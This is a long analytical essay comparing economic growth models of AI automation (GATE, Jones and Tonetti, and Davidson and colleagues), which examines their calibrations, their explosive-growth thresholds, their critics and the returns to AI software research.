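In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub called GATE an impressive achievement, expected its treatment of hardware and software progress to become a benchmark, and recommended it for a good economics journal. His main reservation was that ρ is a single number that never changes, whereas an AI system that does routine work may at first make an experienced lawyer more valuable, then later supervise or replace the lawyer. He warned that many of the model's qualitative predictions "might be fragile to a dynamic rho", or to large differences in ρ between parts of the economy.

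This objection matters more than any doubt about the date, because Epoch asks readers to trust the qualitative predictions. Going by the table above, if ρ were −5 for the tasks that remain at the 90% stage, the ceiling would fall from around 45 times the original output toward 6. But a changing ρ could also help growth, if AI made it easier to do without the remaining tasks. Erdil and colleagues concede in their paper that the real pattern is more complex than one constant can capture, and cite the same work on human–AI cooperation that Golub recommended. Potlogea and Ho reply that stronger bottlenecks had less effect than they expected, which addresses a lower ρ but not one that changes or differs between tasks.

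In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast *Justified Posteriors*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) both put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at around one in a thousand, before and after reading the paper. Benzell reasoned that even if an AI able to do all non-physical work appeared immediately, it could do perhaps a quarter of all work without new equipment, and it would have to take over nearly all of that quarter within two years to produce such growth.

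They also tried the online version of the model and found no way to switch off the acceleration. Even with the most pessimistic setting for the compute needed for full automation, growth reached 10% in about 2030. When Andrey Fradkin changed another setting, the stretch of compute over which automation happens, from 55% to 40%, the very high growth came in 2028 instead of 2027. He thought it suspicious that a number nobody knows could move the result. But a one-year shift is small compared with the fact that no permitted setting produced a decade of ordinary growth. The conclusion that rapid growth is robust partly reflects the range of settings Epoch offers.

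Some of their objections are weaker. Benzell mocked the assumption that machines already do 10% of tasks, as if the number had no source, but Erdil and colleagues had given two indirect ones: the share of world output spent on computing and an estimate of how far automation changed American work between 1987 and 2017.

Benzell's complaint about saving is stronger. The planner's preferences matter mainly because they set the saving rate, which controls how quickly the loop runs. If income moves from workers to owners of capital, the result depends on whether those owners save more or spend more, and a single planner acting for everybody can't represent that. Benzell had asked Besiroglu to let users set the saving rate directly, and was annoyed that they still could not. Fradkin valued GATE mostly because it lets technologists and economists argue about the same written assumptions. Benzell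 agreed, but did not consider it a practical tool yet.

Potlogea and Ho reply to such criticism in general terms. They write that no single model can include every bottleneck, and that the more they add, the more they risk forcing the model to give the answer they want. They also point out that critics fault GATE both for omitting things that would slow growth (the need for robots and slow adoption) and for omitting things that would speed it up (new inventions and self-improving software). These opposing omissions are a good reason to be uncertain about the long run. They do less to support the early growth figures, because the need for robots and slow adoption would hold back growth in the first few years, while new inventions take time to raise output.

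### The missing $25 trillion

Only GATE's investment prediction can already be compared with events. TrendForce, a market research firm, estimates that nine large cloud companies, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba, will spend $957 billion on capital investment in 2026. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that this is 106% more than in 2025, so they spent about $465 billion in 2025, or 0.4% of world output. The comparison is rough, since the total includes spending unrelated to AI and leaves out other companies. But the planner's $25 trillion is more than fifty times the 2025 figure, and even the 15% of world output that remains after the two additions is about 35 times that figure.

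The direction of the prediction has held up better. In June 2025, Potlogea and Ho used the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had promised for the Stargate data centers as an example of a large sum that looked small beside the model's prediction. The nine companies are now spending nearly twice that in a single year, and analysts keep raising their estimates. In August, TrendForce estimated 2026 spending at $886.7 billion, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). For 2027 it expects growth of 60%, up from an earlier forecast of 50%, which would take spending above $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. If spending kept growing by 60% a year after that, it would reach $25 trillion in 2033, eight years later than in the model.

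Such growth may not last. Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reports that the largest cloud companies' investment will use almost all the cash their businesses generate in 2026. They would have to borrow or sell shares to increase investment much faster, a constraint that GATE's planner does not face. Investment would also rise in a bubble, so its growth does not confirm that more investment is worthwhile.

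GATE's overestimate of investment directly weakens its claim about growth in the early years. Growth of over 20% at 30% automation requires automation to be fast, and in the model heavy investment makes it fast. The damage is smaller than a fiftyfold gap in spending suggests, because in GATE's cost equation fifty times the spending buys only about three to five times as many new chips in a year. Still, a gap in chips of that size compounds year after year, so with real-world investment the economy would reach each level of automation later and grow more slowly on the way.

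How much else in GATE is wrong depends on why investors spend so little. Potlogea and Ho list many possible reasons and say they can't identify the main one. If AI companies expect competitors and customers to get most of the benefit, or can't raise the money, GATE may be right about what AI could do to growth and wrong only about when. Expected regulation or taxes could discourage investors in the same way, though regulation might also slow the use of AI.

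Other explanations would undermine the growth claim as much as the investment prediction. In the launch post, the Epoch AI team attributed the unrealistic investment to the assumption that AI without a body can replace people at every task, when in practice many tasks will need robots. The same assumption lets growth take off so early in the simulations. If it is the main reason for the unrealistic investment, the failed investment prediction is evidence against the growth results too. Potlogea and Ho also acknowledge that investors may see an important flaw in the model that they themselves have missed.

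They nevertheless take the gap as some reason to think that the world underinvests. The inference is weak because the gap could also mean that the model is wrong, and they have already rejected its growth forecast for the same period. It would be stronger if they could show that the gap comes from something that distorts investors' choices without lowering the returns to AI.

The claim that growth becomes explosive once AI can do everything depends much less on the level of investment. At that point no human task holds output back, as in the full-automation case of Aghion, Jones and Jones. Low investment would delay that point and lower the growth rate after it, but it would not bring the bottlenecks back. Investors may doubt that AI will ever be able to do everything, but GATE can't help settle whether they are right, because AI reaches that point in every version of the model.

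## Jones and Tonetti: forecasts that changed between drafts

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, two Stanford economists, start from measurements of what automation has done to growth so far, which GATE lacks. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, they estimate how fast machines have taken over tasks in the United States since 1950, build a growth model that fits the record, and run it forward. Growth in their main case is far slower than in GATE. They have circulated several versions during 2026, and the dated forecasts changed each time, as they warned in January that they would.

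### Fast machines and slow people

In the model, output comes from many essential tasks, with σ below 1. Firms do each task with machines or people, whichever is cheaper. Machines improve much faster than people, so firms hand one task after another to machines.

A firm replaces a welder once a robot can do the same weld at the same cost, so the switch itself saves no money and adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. If they improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster, the robot's productivity doubles relative to the welder's in about twenty years.

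That 3.6 points is the March estimate for American private business since 1950. It depends on the share of tasks that machines did at each date, which no statistical office publishes. Jones and Tonetti got these shares using Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the literature. For each sector, the tool listed a hundred or more essential tasks and estimated, decade by decade, how far machines had taken over each one. By this count, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

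Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and in January they identified it as the main weakness in their results. If the true rate of automation were half their estimate, their lower bound for the machines' lead would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1.

With the measured rate, automation explains most of past growth. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, private business would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth since then. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did, but the other tasks would soon have held output back.

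The evidence that σ is below 1 is fairly good. Computing power has grown enormously, yet the share of income that American businesses pay for computers rose only from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computers could easily replace other inputs, that share should have kept rising. The current data center boom might bring a sustained rise, which would weaken this evidence. It is much less clear how far σ is below 1. Jones and Tonetti rely on estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor, most of which are between 0.3 and 0.7, and treat them as an upper bound on σ.

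The last part of the model is a feedback loop. The economy spends a fixed share of output on research, and new ideas make machines much better and people slightly better. Firms then automate more tasks, which raises output and therefore research spending. Because research uses the same goods as everything else, automating production also automates research.

### What unlimited software would add

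How strongly weak links act shows up in a calculation with no dates in it. Suppose machines could suddenly do some tasks in unlimited amounts, and those tasks receive a share s of all spending. With σ below 1, output depends on a sum of terms with a negative exponent, and each group's part of the sum equals its share of spending. The term for the unlimited tasks drops to zero, which leaves 1−s of the sum. Undoing the exponent gives

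new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Tasks that become unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | +0.5% | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Half of all paid work, a third of GDP | +11% | +19% | +50% | +238% |
| Tasks worth half of GDP | +19% | +35% | +100% | +700% |

In talks, Jones says that infinite software would make us just 2% richer, which is the result for σ = 0.5. The second row is for AI that does all cognitive work. The gain there is 50% with January's σ of 0.5 and 19% with March's 0.3, though the March draft prints 18%. Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* was published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in the summer. According to Conversable Economist (2026), the blog of the journal's managing editor, Timothy Taylor, the published version has GDP rising by 19% if AI replaces half of all inputs. That fits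 σ = 0.2.

These gains are small partly because, in the formula, the people AI replaces do no other work. If all the freed workers and machines moved to the remaining tasks, the exponent would become 1/(1−σ), and AI that did a third of the economy's work would raise output by 78% at σ = 0.3.

A gain's effect on annual growth also depends on how long the gain takes. A 19% gain within ten years would add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, almost doubling the American rate for a decade. Jones and Tonetti made this point about their 50% figure in January, but the March draft omits the passage.

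### Three sets of numbers in half a year

The January draft had one main simulation, in which automation continues as it has since 1950. In March, Jones and Tonetti added a second, in which machines throughout the economy pull ahead of people as fast as they have in the computer industry. Jones's slides from May call this case "Moore's Law everywhere". Peter McCluskey read a later version in July and reported on the blog Bayesian Investor that it has the same 13% growth by 2040, with σ at 0.2.

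| | January | March | May to July |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Past continues: growth at the start (2020) | 1.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Past continues: first two income gains marked on the chart | 4%, 19% | 3%, 13% | 4%, 15% |
| Fast case: growth in 2030 | no such case | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Fast case: growth in 2040 | no such case | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Fast case: income in 2050 relative to trend | no such case | 7.4 times | 23.5 times |

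The gains in the third row compare income per person with what it would be if growth stayed at its starting rate. The January draft gave gains of 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060. The March draft also gives its 13% gain for 2060, but that conflicts with its own growth rates. If growth rises smoothly from 2% in 2020 to 2.5% in 2075, the gain is about 13% by 2075 and only around half as much by 2060. The 2060 date seems to be left over from the January draft.

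The forecast changed much more in the fast case, where projected income in 2050 more than tripled between the March and May drafts. In the March draft, income becomes infinite by around 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

The early numbers had already spread by then. According to Balsinde's summary in *Past Automation and Future*, Jones and Tonetti said in a February talk that explosive growth may come "with a 75-year delay", so humanity may have time to deal with inequality and existential risk. Six weeks later, the March draft included a path to infinite income in forty years. The conclusion about risk was doubtful even with the longer delay. In the abstract of his essay, Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, because damaging one link can break the whole chain. His example is a criminal who uses AI to hack the financial system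 or a virology lab.

Several results stayed the same between drafts, although the long-run growth regime changed. In the stable results, machines improve several percentage points a year faster than people, growth accelerates for at least fifty years, and weak links keep the acceleration slow if past trends continue.

### A threshold that moved

Jones and Tonetti summarize the strength of the feedback loop in one number, Φ. Φ applies to their middle scenario, in which the share of tasks that people do shrinks toward zero but never reaches it.

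Let Q be the stock of ideas. In the March calibration, 1% more ideas makes people θ_L = 0.5% better at a task and machines θ_K = 4.13% better. If capital's share of income settles at s_K, output per person grows in the long run at

g = [θ_L + θ_K·s_K/(1−s_K)]·g_Q,

where g_Q is the growth rate of ideas. The machines' gain counts only in proportion to capital's share, but dividing by 1−s_K raises it again, because extra output pays for extra machines.

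Ideas in turn depend on output. Research spending grows at the same rate as total output, which is g plus population growth n. By the ideas equation, the long-run growth of ideas is then r·(g + n), where r is the returns to research. Putting this into the first equation gives g = Φ·(g + n), with

Φ = r·[θ_L + θ_K·s_K/(1−s_K)].

Φ is therefore the extra output, in percent, that 1% more output eventually brings about through better ideas. Solving for g gives

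g = Φn/(1−Φ).

With r = 1/3 and s_K = 0.36, Φ is 0.95 if the past continues. In the fast case, θ_K = 9.96 raises Φ to 2.06. Growth is hyperbolic when Φ is above 1, which is what Jones and Tonetti mean by "explosive". If Φ is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate that is very sensitive to Φ. When the population grows by 1% a year, that rate is 9% at Φ = 0.90, 19% at 0.95 and 49% at 0.98. The steady rate is also proportional to population growth, n, so it would be zero if the population stopped growing.

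In the January draft, Φ was 1.40, so the same scenario ended in a singularity after about 178 years, by the formula 1/(ε·g0) with ε = Φ−1. In the March draft, it ended in steady growth of 19%, after Jones and Tonetti lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.3 and their estimate of the machines' lead from 5.0 points to 3.6. The projected mid-century gain changed by only a few percent.

Even the March draft's conclusion is fragile, because any one of the following changes would push Φ past 1 with the rest of the calibration fixed.

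| Assumption | March value | Growth is hyperbolic if it is | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How quickly ideas get harder to find (β) | 3 | below 2.86 | 3.1 in the estimate that Trammell and Korinek cite |
| Capital's long-run share of income | 36% | above 38% | 33% in 2000, 42% in 2023 |
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | above 3.9 | 5.0 in the January draft |
| People's yearly improvement | 0.5% | above 0.6% | "Introspection" |

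A misprint would also be enough to change the forecast. Capital's long-run share equals 1/(μ(1−σ)), where μ describes how steeply tasks get harder for machines. The March draft gives μ as 3.46, which makes the share 0.41 and Φ about 1.13, implying a singularity. The published 0.36 and 0.95 follow only from μ = 3.93, which the draft lists for a neighboring parameter, so the two values were apparently swapped.

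### Why growth speeds up at all

The direction of growth was the same in every draft, and in the fast case it is much safer to trust than the regime. If past trends continue, however, the acceleration depends on an assumption that all the drafts share.

Jones stresses in his talks that American growth stayed near 2% over 150 years of automation. A model with a feedback loop therefore needs something that held growth back. In the March calibration, this is "other" productivity growth of −0.6% a year. Jones and Tonetti cannot observe it directly, so they calculate it by subtracting the effect of automation and the 0.5% by which they assume people improve from measured productivity growth. They suggest that a worsening allocation of resources could explain a negative figure.

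This drag slowly fades to zero in the simulation. In the long-run equation, removing it adds 0.6/(1−0.36), or about 0.9 percentage points, to annual growth, which is more than the entire 0.5-point acceleration from 2020 to 2075. If the drag stayed at its present size, growth would stay at roughly 2% for decades under the same equation.

The assumption about how fast people improve matters just as much. If they do not improve at all and machines keep their 3.6-point lead, the drag is only −0.1%, Φ falls to 0.69, and long-run growth is 2.2% instead of 19%. This reading of the past is about as plausible as the one in the draft, since Jones and Tonetti doubt that a graduate without a computer is much better at inverting matrices today than in 1950.

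Jones is more cautious in his essay than the simulations are. He calls faster growth "distinctly possible", and in his slides he includes a "business as usual" scenario, in which AI is the latest in a series of great inventions, each needed to keep growth from falling below 2%. Neither calibration produces business as usual in the next fifty years.

### Three endings, one path

Jones and Tonetti also simulated two other endings. In one, machines eventually do every task, capital receives all income, and output becomes infinite. In the other, people must always do 3% of tasks, labor ends up with all income, and growth falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. These two paths and the middle one are indistinguishable until the last years of this century, even though they lead to different growth regimes.

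People still did 19% of tasks in 2023. If machines take over 1.7% of those each year, about 5% remain after 75 years, or somewhat fewer if automation speeds up. The scenarios differ only in what happens to the last 3% of tasks, which the economy has not reached by then. A forecaster could therefore be wrong about whether some tasks will always need people and still be right about income in 2060.

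The path to 2060 therefore deserves more trust than the threshold, which reverses the usual order. The path depends on tasks that machines are taking over now, but there is no data on how machines will do at the last tasks to be automated, which determine the threshold.

This holds only while automation is slow. At the computer industry's rate of about 4% a year, people's share of tasks would fall to 3% within 46 years even without acceleration, and in the fast case the long-run outcomes diverge before 2060. Over the next two decades, the rate at which machines take over tasks matters more than the growth regime. By 2040, growth has barely risen above 2% in one of the March draft's two calibrations and is 9.6% in the other.

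### Has the fast case begun?

The fast case starts in 2020, so its early years can be compared with actual growth. Income per person grows by 4.2% in 2020 in the March version and by 4.7% in the May version. Interpolating to 2030 gives growth of about 5% or 6% for 2026, with income about a sixth above its old trend. American growth has stayed near 2%, and Trammell and Korinek found no general acceleration when they updated Nordhaus's tests to 2025.

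So the fast case was wrong about its first years. This refutes its dates but not its mechanism, which could start later. If machines everywhere began to pull ahead at the faster rate in 2027, the March version would reach infinite income around 2067. But a dated forecast needs a starting year, and the model does not determine one.

"Moore's Law everywhere" is also less extreme than its name suggests. In the March calibration, machines' productivity grows 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people's, so their relative productivity doubles every seven or eight years. Jones's figure for computers, 100 million times as many transistors as in the early 1970s, implies a doubling about every two years. The fast case uses the computer industry's rate of automation but leaves out much of the industry's other progress. TFP in computers and electronics grew by 12.8% a year from 1987 to 2017, three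 times the growth rate at the start of the fast case.

Jones and Tonetti describe their calibrations as two extremes and expect reality to be a mix, but they give no probabilities. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that he was "going back and forth" between the view that automation is nothing new and the view that this time it feels different, and that he finds both useful.

### Objections to the model and to its inputs

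In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) discusses the January draft and thinks the trouble lies in its model. Coey points out that the model's parts would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who expects AI to be different. Coey suggests five changes.

One objection is that the model doesn't let researchers aim at bottlenecks. It assumes that each new idea improves machines at the same rate in every task, whereas in reality the most valuable inventions would be those that relieve a bottleneck. But inventors in 1970 had the same incentive, and the measured 1.7% a year already includes their success. The objection changes the forecast only if AI makes it easier than before to aim research at a particular task.

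Coey also doubts that the constants in the ideas equation will stay constant. AI may help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments, which would lower β or raise λ, the exponent on research effort. The calibration already sets λ to 1, its usual maximum, so only β has room to change. A fall in β from 3 to 2.8 would make growth hyperbolic in the middle scenario. This is a serious objection to the predicted growth regime, but it matters less for the path before 2060 because the regime takes so long to show up in growth.

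The same is true of Coey's point that people and machines often do a task together, whereas firms in the model use one or the other. If better machines made people better at the bottleneck tasks, the 0.5% would be too low, and 0.6% is enough to raise Φ above 1.

Coey's proposal to add "digital workers", a stock of AI labor that grows with investment, would change the model less than it seems to. Machines in the model can already replace people completely in any automated task. Digital workers would make automation faster and broader, because the same AI could take over many tasks at once, and the model would represent this as a higher rate of automation.

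The model's most damaging omission for forecasts of the next ten years is probably self-improving AI. In the model, ideas raise output, output funds research, and research produces ideas of every kind, so the loop is no faster than the economy as a whole. AI that improves AI could form a much faster loop, such as the one Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek model. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building them.

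McCluskey accepts the model but rejects its inputs. He expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, and robots that can do general labor as well as a typical person by around 2030. He believes the Jones and Tonetti model would reproduce his forecast if given these assumptions, and that nearly all of the disagreement comes from when such robots will arrive. He thinks σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links, and that energy will be a bigger constraint. He notes that the data behind the calibration end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

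In the model, machines would have to take over about 34% of the remaining human tasks every year from 2023 on to leave people with only 1% of tasks in 2030. The past rate has been 1.7% a year for private business and about 4% for the computer industry.

McCluskey is right about σ only if machines do every essential task. Suppose people keep doing tasks that receive 5% of spending today, while everything else becomes unlimited. By the formula for unlimited software, output rises 20-fold if σ is 0.5, but only 3.6-fold if it is 0.3 and 2.1-fold if it is 0.2. McCluskey replies that professional sport and dementia care may stay human, and that the economy can expand without them. That may well be true of factories and power plants. But GDP also counts care and sport, and as other goods become cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on whatever remains scarce. So McCluskey could be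 right about physical production and still be wrong about GDP growth.

McCluskey's evidence on robots is mostly indirect. He cites the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, and argues that the trend will carry over to physical work now that software is no longer the main obstacle. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading slowly more than twenty years after driverless vehicles finished a desert race in 2005. If Erdil's forecast of laundry-folding robots in 2027 came true, it would be early evidence for McCluskey, although rewiring an old house, one of the tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades, is much harder.

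## The Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek model: a measurable threshold and a six-year simulation

Jones and Tonetti's model has a single feedback loop that improves every kind of machine, whereas AI has several loops of its own in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026). They derive an inequality that determines whether growth keeps accelerating, and they run a simulation in which output becomes infinite within six years. They call growth "explosive" when it is faster than exponential, even if it is still only 3% a year, and in their equations such growth is hyperbolic.

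### Four routes back to AI labor

The central quantity is AI labor, the amount of work AI systems can do. It is the number of chips multiplied by the quality of each chip and by the efficiency with which software uses them.

More AI labor leads to still more AI labor by four routes. AI can write better software or design better chips. It can produce goods and services, and the economy spends part of the extra output on chips. It can also do research that raises productivity in the rest of the economy, which increases output and therefore chip purchases.

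Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 1 and AI labor rises by 1%. If AI does a share fS of the tasks in software research, software research effort rises by fS%. In the long run, software efficiency rises by fS·rS%, where rS is the returns to software research. Chip quality likewise rises by fH·rH%, where fH and rH are the equivalent values for hardware research.

In production, output first rises by fY·(1−α)%, where 1−α is labor's share of income. The economy saves part of the gain and builds more ordinary machines, which raise output further. As this repeats, the total gain approaches the initial gain divided by 1−α, which is fY%. General research raises productivity by fA·rA%, and the same process turns that into fA·rA/(1−α)% more output.

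Because AI labor is a product, these percentages add up. Growth is hyperbolic if

fY + fS·rS + fH·rH + fA·rA/(1−α) > 1.

The left side is the percentage by which AI labor eventually rises because of the original 1%. It plays the same role as Φ in Jones and Tonetti's model.

### Where the line lies

Davidson and colleagues take the returns to research from earlier studies of research productivity and algorithmic progress. The weights are 1 for production, about 1 for software research, about 5 for chip research and 0.53 for general research, which has returns of 0.32 and a labor share of 60%. They add up to 7.53, so if AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, growth becomes hyperbolic once that share passes 1/7.53, or 13%. Halving the weight on chip research raises the threshold to 20%.

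The table gives the left side of the condition for several patterns of automation.

| Tasks that AI does | Weights as above | Half the weight on chips | Half the weight on software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3% in every sector | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| All software research | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | 1.20 | 0.83 |
| 20% of chip research | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
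| All general research | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| All production | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 13% threshold depends mostly on the chip figure. If rS were 0.5, the threshold would rise only to 14%. The third row, which is the case Davidson and colleagues simulate, depends mostly on software and falls below the line if rS is less than about 0.67. So evidence about software research, which takes up most of the debate, matters a great deal for the six-year simulation but little for the 13% threshold.

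The chip figure is uncertain. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough research note from the institute where Tom Davidson works, starts from returns of about 5 for all the inputs to chip research. Human thinking makes up perhaps 60% of those inputs, which lowers the figure to 3. But a better chip also makes it possible to train a more capable model, which might double the figure to 6. Forethought then lowers it to about 4 because easy discoveries run out, and lowers it again, by an unstated amount, because experts think current chip designs are nearing fundamental limits. In the condition, returns of 4 put the threshold at 15%, returns of 3 at 18%, and returns of 1 at 28%. All three are far below full automation, so the qualitative finding holds even if the chip figure is far off.

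In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for a wider audience, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write that automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in final goods production. By the weights above, it does five times as much as automating a production task and a little over nine times as much as automating a general research task, so they seem to have mixed up the two comparisons.

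Growth would also rise well before the threshold. Davidson and colleagues calculate that long-run growth doubles when AI does 8% of tasks. The rounded weights above put this at 7%, and at 12% they give long-run growth nine times its old rate. The economy therefore changes little as it crosses the threshold. Growth eventually settles at a very high rate just below it and never settles just above it, but the difference takes a long time to show.

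The column describes the labor share, the returns to research and the automated share of tasks as "all observable". The labor share is, but the automated share is much harder to observe. Jones and Tonetti had to estimate theirs with an AI research tool. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that nobody has a full list of the tasks in AI research or a record of which ones AI does. Anthropic staff have sorted their own model research into 378 categories, weighted by staff time, but they published only totals.

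*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives one such total. Anthropic reports that AI did 1% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. If 26% held for all software research, the software term would be 0.26, and the threshold would be at 11% automation in the other sectors. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for chip research, where each percentage point counts five times as much.

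### What the six years need

Davidson and colleagues treat the condition as a threshold that does not determine timing. In their column they call the argument "a statement about possibility" and write that an economy close to the threshold may take many decades to reach the singularity. The six-year figure comes from a separate exercise, in which AI does all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere. In the column they call this exercise an "illustrative back-of-the-envelope calibration" that leaves out bottlenecks. In the paper's abstract they call it a "simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress", and readers who see only the abstract may take it for a firmer result.

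The left side of the condition is 1.33 in this case. Calculating a date from this requires the starting growth rates of software, chips and output, and the share of output that goes into new chips. The simulation also keeps people in their present sectors, though workers would presumably move as AI took over their tasks. The six years begin on the day AI takes over all software research, and the model does not predict when that will be.

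The starting growth rates matter more than the inequality suggests. If rS is exactly 1, the rate of software progress is proportional to total computing power, so it stays constant when the number and quality of chips are fixed and doubles when computing power doubles. According to figures in the column, the world's stock of computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the computation needed for a given level of AI performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. A simulation that starts from trends like these begins with a fast chip build-out and fast software progress. The chip loop, which depends on 5% automation, would take much longer to produce the same pace on its own.

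If every growth rate starts at half the assumed level, the economy follows the same path at half the speed, and the singularity comes after about twelve years. At a third of the level, it comes after about eighteen. This is because, apart from population growth, only the growth rates set the time scale in the equations. The 1.33 does not change in either case, just as the starting growth rate had no effect on ε in the toy equation.

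A critic can therefore accept the condition and reject the date. Someone could also, in principle, think that AI will make growth very fast within six years but that some bottleneck will end the acceleration later. In that case, the threshold would be wrong but the first few years of the simulated path would be roughly right.

### Bottlenecks turn a level into a speed

The condition assumes σ = 1, but Davidson and colleagues think that bottlenecks are "an important feature" of the economics of AI. With σ below 1, AI labor becomes less valuable as it becomes more plentiful. Suppose AI does 20% of tasks in every sector and σ is 0.5. At first, adding 1% more AI labor is equivalent to adding 0.2% more of all labor, and the left side of the condition is 1.5, well above the threshold. After a tenfold increase in AI labor, adding 1% more is equivalent to adding only 0.024% more of all labor, and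 the left side falls to 0.18, so growth speeds up for a while and then fades.

They find that the result still holds if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset this. The threshold then applies to the speed of automation rather than its level, and the economy has to keep exceeding it. This condition is more demanding, and harder to check because one can't tell from a single year's data whether it will continue to hold.

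Tadepalli works out such a speed for AI research alone, holding the numbers of chips and human researchers fixed. Two conditions must hold. First, each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double efficiency, the amount of research that AI can do per unit of computing power on tasks it has already taken over. The second condition concerns capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency gains alone are not enough because the tasks still left to humans limit overall progress. Capability gains alone are not enough because the fixed stock of chips has to be spread over more and more tasks, with no additional automated researchers to do them.

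However much computing power AI has, total research can't exceed a ceiling proportional to h^(−1/(1−σ)), where h is the share of tasks that only people can do. The capability condition requires each doubling of research effort to more than double this ceiling. With σ = 0.61, which Tadepalli takes from GATE, AI has to take over at least 24% of the remaining human-only tasks at every doubling. The figure rises to 38% with σ = 0.3 and to 50% with σ = 0, the most severe bottleneck possible.

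To estimate the actual figure, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of how long a task, in human working time, AI can complete with a 50% success rate. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. Combined with the spread of task lengths in METR's collection, this implies that each doubling of research effort automates about 60% of the remaining human tasks. On these numbers, even the most severe bottleneck would not stop AI from speeding up its own research. Bottlenecks are a much stronger constraint in the economy as a whole, where Jones and Tonetti find that machines automate 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

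The 60% estimate rests on the generous assumptions that AI research resembles the 96 tasks in METR's sample and that a task's difficulty depends only on how long it takes a person. If choosing a research direction takes a scientist an afternoon but AI can't do it for a decade, the estimate is too high. Tadepalli's range for the returns on the capability side is accordingly wide, with a main calibration of 3.45 and a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, against a threshold of 1.

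Cunningham and colleagues, who include Halperin, derive a condition of the same type for AI research. They multiply the elasticities along each feedback loop, add the products, and check whether the total exceeds 1. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. They stress that the elasticities can change as capabilities rise, so crossing that threshold may produce only a spurt, although they think even that would be notable.

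### Returns to software research

The efficiency condition amounts to rS exceeding 1, the threshold at which AI speeds up its own progress with no new chips. Researchers usually estimate rS by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. In logarithms these are 0.92 and 0.86, and the ratio is 1.07.

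Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates. Ege Erdil and colleagues based theirs on computer chess, Davidson and Houlden on computer vision, and Ho and Whitfill on language models and computer vision.

| Source | Domain | Central estimate of rS | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
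| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Daniel Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4 with no central figure. Forethought reports their range as 0.5 to 2 once they allow for limited computing power for experiments. Most central estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges lies entirely above it. The six-year simulation requires only 0.67, because the other sectors contribute the rest. Every central estimate exceeds 0.67, but three of the five ranges extend below it.

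An rS near 1 is very bad for dates. In Ord's case of AI that does all the research with a fixed stock of chips, the ideas equation gives

d(ln g)/dt = λ·g·(1 − 1/r),

where g is the growth rate of efficiency. If efficiency starts by tripling every year and λ is 1, progress becomes ten times faster in 1.7 years when r is 1.9, in 4.9 years when it is 1.2, and in 12.5 years when it is 1.07. At 1 or below, it never does. Chan and colleagues, who use Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, give about 1.5 years for the tenfold speed-up, after which a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. That is close to the result for the top of their range, so it seems to need either high returns or a faster start than tripling.

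Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that duplicated work may matter more once AI does the research, because automation would allow an explosion in the number of researchers. A million copies of one AI system might be especially likely to duplicate work. The estimates above measure the ratio λ/β, so a lower λ with the same ratio doesn't change the threshold. But halving λ doubles all the times in the previous paragraph.

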